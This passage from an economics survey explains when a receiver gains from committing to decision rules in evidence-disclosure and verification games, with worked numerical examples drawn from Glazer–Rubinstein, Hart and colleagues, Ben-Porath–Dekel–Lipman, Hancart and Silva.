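The same comparison determines when full learning is possible for other payoffs, provided that the firm can treat a candidate caught lying as if he had no skill. With two skills, a candidate who has both must gain no more from being known for them than the sum of what he would gain from each alone. Carroll and Egorov prove that this condition always holds when the skills are substitutes, so that having one makes the other less valuable. If only the better skill matters, for instance, the firm tests whichever one the candidate says is better. When the skills are complements, full learning is impossible. If only the weaker skill matters, the firm would always have to test coding to deter people who are good only at maths, and always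 have to test maths to deter people who are good only at coding.

This also explains why the employer in the hiring example could not avoid errors. A candidate who scored 0.6 in each of his two jobs is worth hiring, but he would not be if either score were zero. With a yes-or-no decision, the two scores are complements for him, and no way of checking only one of them can reveal everything.

The result depends on candidates knowing their own skills exactly and on the test measuring those skills without noise. Carroll and Egorov describe a professor who asks students to report their relative strengths and then sets an exam with one randomly chosen question. They think this might be a bad exam, because one answer is a noisy signal and students may not know what they are best at.

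### When the sender steers the check

In the 2004 model the receiver designs the conversation for her own benefit. Ball and Gao (2025), in *Checking Cheap Talk*, drop that assumption. A seller describes his product, and the buyer checks one attribute and then decides whether to buy, doing what is best for her at each step. The seller's words would be cheap talk if she could not check anything, but here they can influence which attribute she checks.

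Suppose a phone has a camera and a battery, each equally likely to be good or bad, and is worth 0, 1 or 2 to the buyer depending on how many are good. The price is 0.8. If the seller says nothing, she checks either one and buys if it is good. He makes a sale half the time, and her average gain is 0.35. Now suppose he first names the better of the two, choosing at random if they are equal, and she checks that one and buys if it is good. He makes a sale three quarters of the time, and her average gain rises to 0.40.

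At a price of 1, she gains 0.25 with or without his advice, so the whole benefit of the advice goes to the seller. Above 1, the phone is worth buying only if both parts are good, so she would rather check the part he did not name. He would then name the worse part to send her to the better one, and his advice would tell her nothing. With more attributes, he can keep his advice credible at somewhat higher prices by naming several good ones and letting her pick which to check. Ball and Gao show that at the highest price where each such arrangement still works, the buyer gains nothing from it.

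## When does committing to a decision rule gain the receiver nothing?

Commitment cannot hurt the receiver, because she can always commit to the rule she would have followed anyway. It usually helps, because it binds her to do something she would later prefer not to do. For example, a teacher can announce an exam to get her students to study. Once they have studied, she would rather not hold the exam and have to mark it, and students who foresee this won't study unless something binds her to hold it.

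In a large class of problems where a sender has evidence, the best decision rule the receiver could announce gives her no more than she would get by responding as she sees fit to whatever he shows. Commitment might seem useful because he won't show unfavourable evidence if she will use it against him, and a promise to go easy on him might bring it out. Glazer and Rubinstein, who first noticed that commitment adds nothing in such problems, called this quite rare among problems of this kind, and in 2006 they knew of no general principle that explained it.

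This section is about commitment by the receiver. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) belongs to a different line of work, on what a sender gains by committing to a disclosure policy. It covers a sender who starts out uninformed and chooses what evidence to look for.

### The professor and the dean

Without commitment, the dean in the example from Hart and colleagues pays 90 for good news and 50 for silence. Half of all professors have no evidence and are worth 60, so she underpays them by 10. A quarter are worth 30 and hide their bad news, so she overpays them by 20. Her loss is the squared gap between salary and worth, which averages 0.5·10² + 0.25·20² = 150.

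Now suppose she can commit in advance to a salary for each kind of evidence and for silence. She has no reason to change the 90 she pays for good news, since only one type can show it and he is worth exactly 90. She can still vary what she pays for silence and for bad news.

| What the dean announces | Pay for silence | Pay for bad news | What the professor with bad news does | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
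| What she would do without commitment | 50 | 30 | Hides it | 150 |
| A bonus for showing bad news | 50 | 52 | Shows it | 171 |
| No inference from silence | 60 | 30 | Hides it | 225 |
| Silence treated as bad news | 30 | 30 | May as well show it | 450 |

The bonus fails because it goes to the professor with bad news, who is worth less than a professor with no evidence. He can always keep quiet, so he shows his evidence only if that pays at least as much as silence, and any bonus moves his salary further from the 30 he is worth. The dean could instead make showing bad news relatively attractive by cutting the salary for silence, but this would cut the pay of professors with no evidence, whom she already underpays. She therefore does best by setting the two salaries equal. The single salary that minimises her loss over both groups is their average worth, 50, which is what she would have paid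 without commitment.

Commitment can still change what she learns. If she commits to a salary of 50 for bad news as well as for silence, the professor loses nothing by showing his bad news. She may then find out that he is worth 30, but she must still pay him 50. If she were free to pay him 30, he would keep quiet. So she may know more than she would without commitment, but every type gets the same salary and her loss is still 150.

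Hart and colleagues apply the result to the right to remain silent. In the United States, judges and juries may not hold a defendant's silence against him. Since the receiver draws the same inferences under the best rule as in equilibrium, Hart and colleagues conclude that courts should allow adverse inferences. The third row of the table applies the American rule to the dean's problem, where it raises her loss by half. That loss measures only the accuracy of the decision. A right to silence may also protect suspects from pressure to confess, which the model leaves out, so the example doesn't settle whether the rule is worth having.

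### Why a rule cannot break up the pool

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, explain the result by asking how the receiver might improve on the equilibrium. If she identifies a type exactly, she is already doing what is best for her, so any improvement must come from a group of types who pool, whom she treats according to their average.

Some types in the pool are worth more than the pool's average. Both they and the receiver would gain if the receiver could single them out and treat them better. If they remain in the pool, they must lack evidence that would set them apart, and committing to a rule does not give them any.

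Other types are worth less than the average. They may well hold evidence that would reveal this, and the receiver could get them to disclose it by offering a reward. But a reward means treating them better than the rest of the pool, and she wanted to identify them in order to treat them worse.

The same thing happens when the value can be any number. Suppose, as before, that the sender has proof of his value v with probability q, and that the receiver's loss is the squared error of her estimate. Let her commit to a response a for silence. A sender with proof can always get a by hiding it, so she cannot give him less. She would like to give him v, so she does that if v is above a and gives him a otherwise. That leaves only a to choose, and her expected loss is

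L(a) = (1−q)·E[(v−a)²] + q·∫(a−v)²f(v)dv, with the integral running from the lowest value up to a

where f is the density of values. Its derivative is

L′(a) = 2·[q·∫F(x)dx − (1−q)·(E[v] − a)]

The derivative of the loss is zero exactly when Jung and Kwon's threshold equation holds, and the loss has only one minimum. The receiver would therefore commit to the same response as the estimate she would form without commitment.

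With uniform values and q = 3/4, commitment leaves the receiver's loss at 1/27. If she committed to respond to silence with 0, every sender with proof would show it, but her loss would rise to 1/12, the same as if nobody showed her anything. This is because her response would be far too low, on average, for the quarter of senders who have nothing to show.

### A guest for the news programme

When a sender cannot show everything he has, the receiver's best rule may be one that she seems unlikely to follow without commitment. Glazer and Rubinstein give the example of a television producer who wants a guest with strong views, whatever they are. The candidate is a hawk with probability 0.2, a dove with probability 0.2, a pretender with probability 0.3, and ignorant with probability 0.3. A hawk can make a hawkish statement, a dove can make a dovish one, and a pretender can make either statement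 but not both. Any candidate can stay silent, and an ignorant one can do nothing else.

Suppose the producer hears a dovish statement and simply rules out the types who could not have made it. That leaves the dove, with probability 0.2, and the pretender, with probability 0.3. The chance that she is hearing a real dove is 0.4, so she turns the candidate down. She does the same after a hawkish statement, so she rejects everyone and is wrong with probability 0.4.

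Her best rule is to invite anyone who makes either statement. She then makes a mistake only with the pretender, so her error is 0.3. The naive reading was wrong because it counted the pretender in full against both statements, although he can make only one.

Without commitment, whether she would follow this rule depends on how often the pretender makes each statement. If he always sounded like a dove, a dovish statement would come from a real dove only 40% of the time, and she would want to break the rule. If he makes each statement half the time, the chance that a dovish statement comes from a real dove is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.15) = 4/7, and the chance is the same for hawks, so she would want to follow the rule. Any split in which he sounds like a dove between one third and two thirds of the time would also make her willing to follow it, although Glazer and Rubinstein describe the equal split as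 a knife-edge condition. The pretender gets on the programme whichever statement he makes, so he has no reason to choose or avoid such a split.

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that this example reflects a general result in their 2006 model. When there are finitely many types, every optimal rule is credible, meaning that senders can choose among equally good statements in a way that makes the receiver want to follow the rule.

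Their proof uses the image of a river. Each statement is a bridge, each type is a group of travellers who can use only certain bridges, and the receiver decides which bridges to open. She wants justified travellers to cross and unjustified ones to stay behind. She need not randomize in her best rule, so each bridge can be either open or closed. The rule is credible if the travellers can divide themselves among the bridges they can use so that unjustified travellers are not a majority on any open bridge and justified travellers are not a majority at any closed one.

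Suppose unjustified travellers outnumber justified ones on some open bridge. If some of the unjustified travellers could also use another open bridge, where justified travellers have a majority, we can move them there. They don't mind, since both bridges are open. Sometimes this takes a chain of moves, in which travellers from one bridge displace travellers on the next. In the television example, one move is enough. If all the pretenders sound like doves, we have some of them sound like hawks instead.

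If no chain of moves solves the problem, then unjustified travellers outnumber justified ones across the set made up of the crowded bridge and every open bridge that its unjustified travellers could reach through such moves. None of the unjustified travellers in this set can use an open bridge outside it. Closing the whole set would therefore have kept out more unjustified travellers than justified ones, so the receiver's rule was not optimal. A symmetric argument covers closed bridges where justified travellers are in the majority.

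In the model where the receiver checks one fact herself, Glazer and Rubinstein also prove that their optimal rule is credible. They derive the sender's strategy from the linear programming problem that gives the rule. Sometimes the strategy is natural, as in the hiring example, where the candidate names his better score.

### When the receiver has more than two responses

In both models, the receiver can only accept or reject. Glazer and Rubinstein warned that their result can fail when the receiver has three actions. In *Credibility and determinism in a game of persuasion*, Sher (2011) identified the key condition, that the receiver's payoff must be a concave function of the sender's.

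For a given type of sender, the receiver's payoff from each action can be plotted against the sender's payoff from the same action. The condition requires the curve through these points to be straight or bend downwards, so that the receiver likes a sure outcome at least as much as any gamble that the sender values equally. It holds automatically with two actions, because a straight line joins any two points. It also holds when the receiver estimates a number with squared-error loss and the sender's payoff equals her estimate. Sher proves that, under this condition, the receiver gains nothing from commitment or randomization.

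With gambles, the receiver can make the sender equally well off in two ways. Suppose the sender's payoffs from three actions are 0, 1 and 2. He is then indifferent between the middle action and an even gamble on the other two. If the receiver prefers the middle action for one type and the gamble for another, she can treat the two types differently without either wanting to imitate the other. To do so, she may have to commit to a response that she would not choose once she knew the type.

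Concavity rules this out because the receiver then prefers the certain action whatever the sender's type. Hart and colleagues point out that it would also be ruled out if she preferred the gamble whatever his type. They propose a more general condition that covers both cases. For every payoff the sender might get, one way of giving it to him must be best for the receiver regardless of his type. Glazer and Rubinstein's example with three actions violates this condition.

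### Several senders, and senders who want different things

Ben-Porath and colleagues extend the result to several senders. In their leading example, a dean has one post to give to a department. Each department wants the post, privately knows how valuable its hire would be, and may have evidence of that value.

They show that the dean can treat each department separately, solving the estimation game described earlier for each one and then giving the post to the department with the highest estimate. Suppose each department has either full proof of its value or none, and her estimates after silence are 50 for English and 40 for history. English is then the favoured department, and it gets the post without showing anything unless history proves a value above 50. In that case, the post goes to whichever department proves the higher value. No rule she could commit to would do better on average.

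The theorem requires that each sender be able to show all his evidence at once. The senders' types must be independent, and each sender's payoff must depend only on the decision and his own type. The receiver's payoff must be a weighted sum of the senders' payoffs, plus a term that depends only on her decision. Each sender's weight depends on his type and may be negative. In the dean's case, a department's payoff is 1 if it gets the post and 0 otherwise, and its weight is the value of its hire.

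The senders can want different things. Ben-Porath and colleagues require only what they call simple type dependence, which means that all types of a given sender must be indifferent between the same decisions, though some types may rank the decisions in the opposite order from others. For example, a manager may be choosing someone for a task that some employees want and others don't. Those who want it try to look competent, and the others try to look incompetent. The condition holds automatically when a sender cares only about whether he gets the task.

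The proof starts from the best rule with commitment and groups each sender's types by how well they do under it. If the receiver responds differently to two types of one sender who do equally well, she could instead respond to both with the average of the two responses. Neither type's payoff would change, because types who agree on which outcomes are equally good also agree on the average. The other senders' expected payoffs and her own would not change either. She therefore loses nothing by treating all types in a group alike, and she needs to know only which group each sender is in.

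Ben-Porath and colleagues then construct an equilibrium without commitment in which she learns at least that much. Any extra information she learns is of no use to her. If it were, she could have changed her original rule to use it with a small probability. Types who strictly preferred telling the truth would still do so, and the equilibrium would already deter the others from lying. The new rule would then be better than the original, which is impossible because the original was already the best one.

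They also find that randomizing does not help the receiver and that a sender's best strategy does not depend on what he believes about the others. The result would therefore be the same if the senders spoke one after another, each hearing those before him.

### A test based on small changes to the rule

These theorems make rather different assumptions, but Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, gives a condition that covers many of them. It concerns the payoff the receiver would get from each rule she might announce if the sender did what was best for himself and settled any ties in her favour. Hancart proves that she gains nothing from commitment if this payoff is continuous at her best rule, so that a slight change to the rule changes her payoff only slightly. The result assumes that the sender has finitely many strategies, that the receiver's payoff is concave in her rule,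 and that both sides' payoffs are linear in the probabilities with which the sender uses his strategies.

The dean's problem shows why her payoff is plausibly continuous in the salaries she sets when every type wants the same thing. The professor with bad news gets the larger of two salaries, one for silence and one for bad news. Suppose both are 50 and he shows the bad news. If the dean raises the salary for silence to 50.01, he switches to hiding it, but his pay rises by only 0.01, so her loss hardly changes.

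Commitment can be valuable when the best rule makes the sender indifferent and the slightest change would lead him to do something much worse for the receiver. Hancart gives an example of this in which the sender holds evidence and the receiver's payoff is close to the kind that Ben-Porath and colleagues assume, but simple type dependence fails.

Hancart's proof starts with the rules close to the best one and the sender's strategies that give the receiver her maximum payoff against the best rule. By continuity, for each nearby rule, at least one of these strategies is still a best response for the sender. A fixed-point theorem then shows that some nearby rule and one of these strategies are best responses to each other when the receiver may choose only among the nearby rules. Since her payoff is concave in the rule, a rule that is best among its neighbours is best overall. The pair is therefore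 an equilibrium without commitment, and it gives her the maximum payoff.

Hancart's result builds on a theorem by Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2026), in *Mechanism design for acquisition of/stochastic evidence*. Hancart describes the theorem as showing that commitment gains the receiver nothing if she is indifferent among all the sender's best responses to her optimal rule. Most of the earlier models have this property. Hancart's continuity condition is weaker. In one of Hancart's examples, the sender discloses evidence about his productivity and also decides whether to improve his skills. He is often indifferent about improving them and the receiver is not, but her payoff is still continuous in the rule and commitment gains her nothing.

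### Which equilibrium?

All of these theorems compare the best rule with a good equilibrium. Many of these games also have worse equilibria, and a receiver in one of them would gain from commitment.

The television example has an equilibrium that is worse for the producer. All four types stay silent, and she would assume that anyone who spoke was a pretender, so nobody gains by speaking. She rejects everyone because only 40% of silent candidates are worth inviting. Her error is then 0.4 instead of 0.3.

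Hart and colleagues construct a similar case in which two types of professor have good news instead of one. With probability 20% he has only good news and is worth 102, and with probability 5% he has both good and bad news and is worth 42. As before, he has no evidence with probability 50% and only bad news with probability 25%. In the good equilibrium, both types with good news show it and nothing else. The dean pays them their average worth, 90, and pays 50 for silence. In the bad equilibrium, everyone keeps quiet and she pays everyone 60. Her expected loss is 294 in the good equilibrium and 594 in the bad one.

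The bad equilibrium depends on how she would interpret good news if she ever saw it. She would pay no more than 60 only if she thought there was at least a 70% chance that the professor was also hiding bad news. Yet professors with only good news are four times as common as those with both. Hart and colleagues note that the standard criteria for ruling out unreasonable beliefs still allow this one.

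They exclude it by assuming that the whole truth has a slight advantage, which they call truth-leaning. It has two parts:

- A sender who does as well by showing all his evidence as by showing some of it shows all of it.
- A receiver who sees evidence that she did not expect takes it at face value, as everything the sender has.

If the dean unexpectedly saw only good news, she would pay 102, so the professor with only good news would show it and the bad equilibrium would no longer hold.

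With this assumption, Hart and colleagues prove a stronger theorem than the earlier ones. All truth-leaning equilibria have the same outcome as the best rule with commitment. The theorem requires all types to want the highest possible reward and to be able to show everything they have. If one type can pass for a second, and the second for a third, then the first must be able to pass for the third. Whatever the receiver believes, her expected payoff must rise smoothly to a single peak as the reward increases and then fall. They show by example that the theorem can fail if any one of its conditions is dropped.

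Truth-leaning makes the proof manageable because it gives every pool the same structure as the dean's. One type in the pool tells the whole truth and is worth at least what he receives. The others pretend to be him and are worth less than they receive. The receiver could separate a pretender only by giving him more than the truthful type gets, even though the pretender is worth less. She therefore can do no better than to keep each pool together.

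Gieczewski and Titova give another reason to expect the good equilibrium. They call an equilibrium coalition-proof if no group of types could announce a joint departure that only they are able and willing to join, and from which all of them would gain if the receiver understood who had joined. The professor's bad equilibrium is not coalition-proof, because the two types with good news could announce that they will both show it. No other type can show it, and their salary would rise from 60 to 90. Gieczewski and Titova prove that in games like those of Hart and colleagues, every truth-leaning outcome is coalition-proof.

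Outside those games, the same test can select an equilibrium that is bad for the receiver. In Gieczewski and Titova's election example, the incumbent keeps his job by not telling the voter which challenger would suit her. This silence is the coalition-proof outcome and gives the voter 0.9, whereas her best equilibrium gives her 1. If she could commit to electing the left-wing challenger after silence, the incumbent could no longer keep his job by staying silent. She could then get 1, as long as he tells her the truth when he has nothing to lose by it. Commitment therefore gains her nothing over her best equilibrium, but 0.1 over the more plausible, coalition-proof one.

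Truth-leaning also has problems when the receiver has only a few actions. Jiang (2020), in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games*, considers a regulator who must approve or reject an aircraft design that is equally likely to be good or bad. If the design is bad, the manufacturer has evidence of this with probability 2/3. Otherwise he has no evidence. The regulator gains 1 from approving a good design and loses 2 from approving a bad one, so she approves only if she is at least two-thirds sure it is good.

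If manufacturers with bad evidence always showed it, a silent manufacturer would have a good design with probability 3/4. The receiver would approve silent manufacturers, so those with bad evidence would prefer to hide it. If they always hid it, the probability would be 1/2 and she would reject. In every equilibrium, they hide the evidence at least a quarter of the time and she rejects every design. Hiding then gains them nothing, so truth-leaning requires them to show the evidence. But if they did, she would approve silent manufacturers again, so no truth-leaning equilibrium exists.

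The method of picking out the good equilibrium fails here, but commitment still gains the regulator nothing. If she approves silent manufacturers with probability q, every bad design is approved with at least that probability, because a manufacturer can hide bad evidence. Her average payoff is then at most q/2 − q = −q/2, so she can do no better than reject everyone.

Jiang proposes a different way to select an equilibrium, by supposing that the sender is slightly unsure of the receiver's payoffs. There is always an equilibrium that is the limit of truth-leaning equilibria as this uncertainty vanishes. In a courtroom, for example, there is an equilibrium in which the prosecutor never presents evidence and the jury always acquits. But a prosecutor who is unsure how lenient the jury is would strictly prefer to present evidence that points to guilt, since it might be enough to convict.

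Finally, a sender may be unable to prove his type because every document he can show is also available to another type. Hart and colleagues give an example with three equally likely types, worth 0, 1 and 3. The type worth 0 can show only one document, and the type worth 1 can show only another. The type worth 3 can show either document, but not both. If he shows the same document as the type worth 1, the receiver estimates 2 for that document and 0 for the other, so he has no reason to switch. If he shows the same document as the type worth 0, she estimates 1.5 for that document and 1 for the other, so again he has no reason to switch. Both outcomes are equilibria and truth-leaning rules out neither, but her expected loss is 2/3 in the first and 3/2 in the second.

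The first equilibrium gives the receiver as much as any rule she could commit to. She might still gain by announcing that equilibrium's estimates in advance, even if she weren't bound by them. If the sender believed her, the type worth 3 would choose the document that makes those estimates correct, and the receiver would then want to use them.

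## When does committing to a decision rule help the receiver?

Commitment starts to help the receiver when one of the conditions behind those theorems fails. The best rule then usually includes a promise that she would rather break once the sender has acted. The promise helps her only if the sender expects her to keep it, so it matters whether a court could enforce it or whether she would worry about her reputation with later senders.

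### When a compromise is worse than nothing

Glazer and Rubinstein use a numerical example to show that their result can fail when the receiver has three actions. We can read their abstract example as a story about grants. A foundation director can give an applicant a large grant, a small grant or nothing, and every applicant prefers them in that order. With probability 0.4 the applicant's project is large and needs the large grant, and with probability 0.6 it is small and needs the small one. The director gains 1 from giving the right grant, loses 1 from giving the wrong one, and gets 0 from giving nothing. An applicant with a small project has plans that prove it is small, but he can leave them out. An applicant with a large project can prove nothing.

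Suppose first that she cannot commit. Anyone who shows plans gets a small grant. If fewer than two thirds of applicants with small projects hid their plans, most applicants who showed no plans would have large projects. She would then give a large grant to anyone who showed no plans, and every applicant with a small project would hide his. So in equilibrium at least two thirds of them hide their plans. If more than two thirds do, she gives everyone a small grant and gets 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If exactly two thirds do, an applicant who shows no plans is equally likely to have either kind of project, so she gets 0 on average from those applicants whatever she does. The other third of the small projects make up 0.2 of all applications, and she gets 1 from each. Her payoff is therefore 0.2 in every equilibrium.

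Now suppose she commits to giving nothing to anyone who doesn't show plans. Applicants with small projects show their plans, because a small grant is better than nothing. She gains 1 from each of them and 0 from the rest, so her payoff is 0.6.

She can do better by randomizing. If applicants value the small grant halfway between nothing and the large one, she can toss a coin to decide whether anyone who shows no plans gets the large grant or nothing. Applicants with small projects are still willing to show their plans, and her payoff rises to 0.6 + 0.4·(1/2) = 0.8.

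Commitment helps the director because her payoff does not have a single peak along the applicants' ranking of the outcomes. For a large project, her payoffs from giving nothing, the small grant and the large grant are 0, −1 and 1. In the dean's problem, separating two pooled types required treating the better one worse, which the dean did not want to do. Here the director can separate them by giving an applicant with a large project nothing, which she prefers to giving him a small grant.

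Hart and colleagues construct a similar case in which the reward can be any number. There are two equally likely types, and for one of them the receiver prefers both a very low and a very high reward to one in the middle. Her average payoff is 1 with commitment and 1/2 in every equilibrium without it.

The director would want to break her promise to refuse applicants without plans. She knows that they all have large projects, and she would gain 1 by funding one. A contract with the applicant would not stop her, because he wants the money and neither of them would go to court. A statute that an auditor or a rival applicant could enforce might stop her. Her reputation might also stop her. If later applicants would notice the exception and stop believing her, she would lose 0.4 on each later application, so she would gain from breaking the promise only if she expects fewer than 2.5 later applications.

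### When the types want different things

Hart and colleagues also vary the dean's problem so that some professors no longer want the highest salary. Half the professors have no evidence, are worth 60 and want the highest salary they can get. The other half have bad news, are worth 30 and want a salary as close as possible to 50, perhaps because a higher one would bring duties they dislike.

Without commitment, the dean pays 30 to a professor who discloses bad news. She pays a silent professor between 45 and 60, depending on how many professors she thinks are hiding bad news. Any salary in that range is closer to 50 than 30 is, so every professor with bad news hides it. The dean therefore pays everyone 45, and her loss is 15² = 225.

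Suppose the dean commits to paying 30 for bad news and 70 for silence. Both salaries are 20 away from 50, so a professor with bad news is willing to show it. She pays him exactly what he is worth and overpays the other half by 10, so her loss falls to 50. Hart and colleagues give 70 as the best salary for silence, but she can do better by changing both salaries. If she pays 30 + x for bad news, she must pay at least 70 − x for silence, which gives errors of x and 10 − x. The sum of their squares is smallest at x = 5, where she pays 35 and 65 and her loss is 25.

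This rule is fragile in a way the earlier ones were not. If she paid 64.99 for silence, the professors with bad news would hide it, and her loss would jump to about 625. The continuity that Hancart requires for commitment to be worthless therefore fails here. She can protect herself with almost no increase in her loss by paying slightly more than 35 for bad news.

Afterwards she would like to cut both salaries by 5, to what she now knows the professors are worth. A professor would lose if she broke her word, so, unlike the applicant for a grant, he has a reason to enforce a contract. Concern for her reputation would also easily be enough to make her keep her word, since a cut would save her 25 on one professor and cost her 200 on each later one who no longer believed her.

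When the types want different things, commitment can help even if the sender has no evidence at all. Hart and colleagues borrow an example from the literature on cheap talk. The value is uniform between 0 and 1, the receiver wants to match it, and the sender always wants a response 1/4 higher. Without commitment, she learns nothing and responds with 1/2, for an expected squared error of 1/12. If she promises to give him whatever he asks for, he asks for exactly 1/4 more than the value, and her expected squared error is 1/16. If she grants requests only up to 3/4, it falls to 1/24. The promise is hard to keep because she can infer the value from any request below the cap, and would then rather respond with the value itself.

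The types can also disagree without ranking the actions differently. In an example of Hancart's, both types prefer the high action to the middle one and the middle one to the low one, but they disagree about how good the middle one is. Type A, with probability 0.4, cannot prove anything. Type B, with probability 0.6, can prove who he is. One set of payoffs that fits the example is:

| Action | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Receiver's payoff if he is A | Receiver's payoff if he is B |
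|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Middle | 2 | 0.75 | 4 | −0.25 |
| High | 3 | 1 | 5 | −1 |

Without commitment, she would respond to B's proof with the low action, which is worst for him. He therefore shows the proof only if silence would also bring the low action, so she treats everyone alike. Her best choice is then the middle action, which gives her 0.4·4 − 0.6·0.25 = 1.45.

With commitment, she can promise to take the middle action if she is shown proof and, if she is met with silence, to take the high action with probability 3/4 and the low action otherwise. B's expected payoff is 0.75 either way, so he is willing to show his proof. A prefers the gamble to the middle action, and so does she when facing A. Her expected payoff rises to 0.4·4.25 − 0.6·0.25 = 1.55.

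She would want to break both promises. B would complain if she gave him the low action after he had proved who he was, but if A's draw came out low, both she and A would prefer the high action. She would therefore have to make the draw in public, because in private she could always announce that it had come out high. Breaking the promise after a low draw would gain her 3, while the rule is worth only 0.1 per sender, so concern for her reputation would make her keep the promise only if she expected about thirty more senders.

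### When the evidence can be wrong

Silva (2020), in *The Importance of Commitment Power in Games with Imperfect Evidence*, points out that the usual models implicitly assume evidence is perfectly accurate. In Silva's model, evidence can be wrong, and the receiver benefits from commitment unless the evidence is perfectly accurate.

In a simple example, an employer wants to pay a worker what he is worth, which is 1 or 2 with equal probability. He knows his worth and wants the highest wage. She will see a reference that is right three times out of four. Without commitment, she learns nothing from what he says about himself, because he would make whichever claim brought the higher wage, whatever his worth. She therefore relies on the reference alone, paying 1.75 if it is good and 1.25 if it is bad. Her expected loss, the average squared difference between his wage and his worth, is 3/16.

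With commitment, she can offer the worker a choice between a fixed wage and a wage that depends on the reference. A weak worker who relied on the reference would get 1.375 on average, so he would accept a fixed wage of 1.375 instead. With squared-error loss, she also prefers a certain wage to a gamble with the same average. Offering the fixed wage reduces her loss to about 0.164. Her best rule offers a choice between a fixed wage of 1.3 and a wage that is 1.9 after a good reference and 1.1 after a bad one. The low wage after a bad reference mainly deters weak workers from relying on the reference, because they get bad references three times as often as strong workers. A weak worker who relied on it would get 1.3 on average, so he takes the fixed wage, and her loss falls to 0.15.

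If the reference is right with probability p, her loss is p(1−p) without commitment. With the best rule it is

p(1−p) / [2·(1 − 2p(1−p))]

| Chance that the reference is right (p) | Loss without commitment | Loss with commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 0.60 | 0.2400 | 0.2308 |
| 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.1500 |
| 0.90 | 0.0900 | 0.0549 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0050 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, commitment helps the receiver unless the reference is useless or perfect. When the reference is nearly perfect, commitment halves a loss that was already very small.

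This promise is harder to keep than the dean's. Only strong workers turn down the fixed wage, so when one of them gets a bad reference, the employer knows that it is wrong. She must still pay him 1.1, although she knows he is worth 2, and both would prefer to cancel the contract. Her reputation gives her little reason to keep the promise, since paying him 2 would reduce her loss by 0.81, while the rule saves her only 0.0375 per worker. For reputation to be reason enough, she would need to expect about 22 more workers, and they would have to be able to tell if she had made an exception.

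Silva (2019), in *Renegotiation-proof mechanism design with imperfect type verification*, studies a receiver who cannot rule out renegotiation. Under the best renegotiation-proof rule, all types above some threshold claim to be the highest type, so she can no longer tell them apart.

Ben-Porath and colleagues give an example in which the worker chooses his referee. The referee reports a number, and no worker can find a referee whose reports average more than the worker's worth. Suppose again that workers are worth 1 or 2 with equal probability. In one equilibrium, the strong worker picks a referee who always reports 2, and the weak worker picks one who reports 2 half the time and 0 otherwise. The employer pays 5/3 if the report is 2 and pays 1 otherwise, and her loss is 1/6.

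If the employer can commit, she can pay whatever the referee reports. No worker then expects more than he is worth, so each may as well choose a referee who reports his worth exactly, and her loss is zero. Without commitment, no equilibrium brings her loss to zero. She would have to pay 2 after every report that a strong worker's referee might give, and a weak worker can always find a referee who sometimes gives such a report. He would gain by choosing that referee, because she would still pay him at least 1 after any other report, knowing that every worker is worth at least that much.

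The promise she would break is to pay 0 after a report of 0. If workers believe it, she never has to keep it, so it costs her nothing, but she also never gets a chance to show that she meant it.

These examples work because the sender and the receiver care about different features of a gamble. When evidence is accurate and the rule involves no randomness, a sender who is indifferent between two messages gets equally good responses to both. With noisy evidence, a worker may expect the same average wage from using either of two referees, but with a different spread. He doesn't mind which referee he uses, but the employer does.

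Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that with one sender and two actions, commitment gains the receiver nothing, even if the evidence is noisy. Suppose, in the example with the referees, that the wage is fixed and the employer can only hire the worker or turn him away. Each side's payoff then depends only on the worker's overall chance of getting the job. If hiring costs 1.5, she hires after a report of 2 and gains 0.125 on average, whether or not she can commit. Ben-Porath and colleagues also report that the result can fail when the receiver must decide which of two senders gets a single prize.

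### When an announcement settles which equilibrium is played

Even when commitment can't improve on the best equilibrium, it can protect the receiver from worse ones. The example with three types worth 0, 1 and 3 has a third equilibrium, worse than the two described earlier. With probability 4/5, the type worth 3 shows the same document as the type worth 0, and otherwise it shows the same document as the type worth 1. The receiver's estimate is then 4/3 after either document, so she learns nothing and her loss is 14/9.

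Suppose the receiver commits to responding with 2 to one document and 0 to the other. The type worth 3 then strictly prefers the document that brings 2, and the receiver's loss is 2/3 whatever anyone expected beforehand. Similarly, the dean can rule out the equilibrium in which she pays every professor 60 by committing to the salaries of the good equilibrium. In both cases the sender must believe the announcement, but nothing has to hold the receiver to it afterwards.

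Sometimes the receiver does need to commit. If all the pretenders happened to sound like doves, the television producer would want to break her best rule, but if she commits to it, her error is the same however they behave.

In Gieczewski and Titova's election example, the voter would be tempted to break a promise to elect the left-wing challenger if the incumbent stayed silent. After his silence, keeping the promise would give her 0.5 on average and breaking it 0.9. With a secret ballot, no court could enforce the promise and nobody could see whether she had kept it, so the incumbent has good reason to doubt it.

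Payoffs can depend heavily on which equilibrium the two sides play. Ali and colleagues study games in which the sender does not want the receiver to know everything, such as the one between a buyer and a monopolist. They show that equilibria of these games can produce virtually any payoffs that a third party could bring about by controlling what the receiver learns. In some equilibria, the sender is worse off than if he had no evidence to show.

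An announcement also has to reach the sender clearly. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) shows that the advantage of moving first disappears if the other side observes the first move with even slight noise. Suppose the professors are certain that the dean has chosen salaries of 35 and 65, but they see only a slightly blurred copy of her salary scale. They will attribute any other figures to the blur. The dean would then want to set the salaries at 30 and 60, since doing so would not change what the professors do, so they cannot be certain of 35 and 65.

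## Should the receiver commit in advance to what she will test?

Regulators, investors and employers rarely rely only on what a sender shows them. A regulator who asks a factory owner for his emission figures can also sample the water downstream. In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, the receiver can check one fact for free, but the sender has no evidence of his own. When the sender does have evidence, the receiver's plans for testing affect what he shows.

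### A test with a few possible outcomes

*Optimal Testing in Disclosure Games* (Lichtig and Mass, 2024) adds a test to Dye's model of uncertain evidence, where the sender has proof of a value x between 0 and 1 with probability q. The receiver's test has at most k possible outcomes, and she specifies the probability Tᵢ(x) of each outcome i for every value x. The cap k represents her limited access to information, since a test with unlimited outcomes could reveal x.

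The receiver announces the test first. Chance then determines the value and whether the sender has proof. If he has proof, he decides whether to show it without knowing how the test will turn out. She then sees the outcome and any proof he has shown, and makes her estimate, with squared-error loss as before.

If he shows his proof, she responds with x and the test adds nothing. If he is silent and the outcome is i, she responds with aᵢ, the average value of the silent senders who get that outcome. He therefore shows his proof when

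x ≥ T₁(x)·a₁ + … + Tₖ(x)·aₖ

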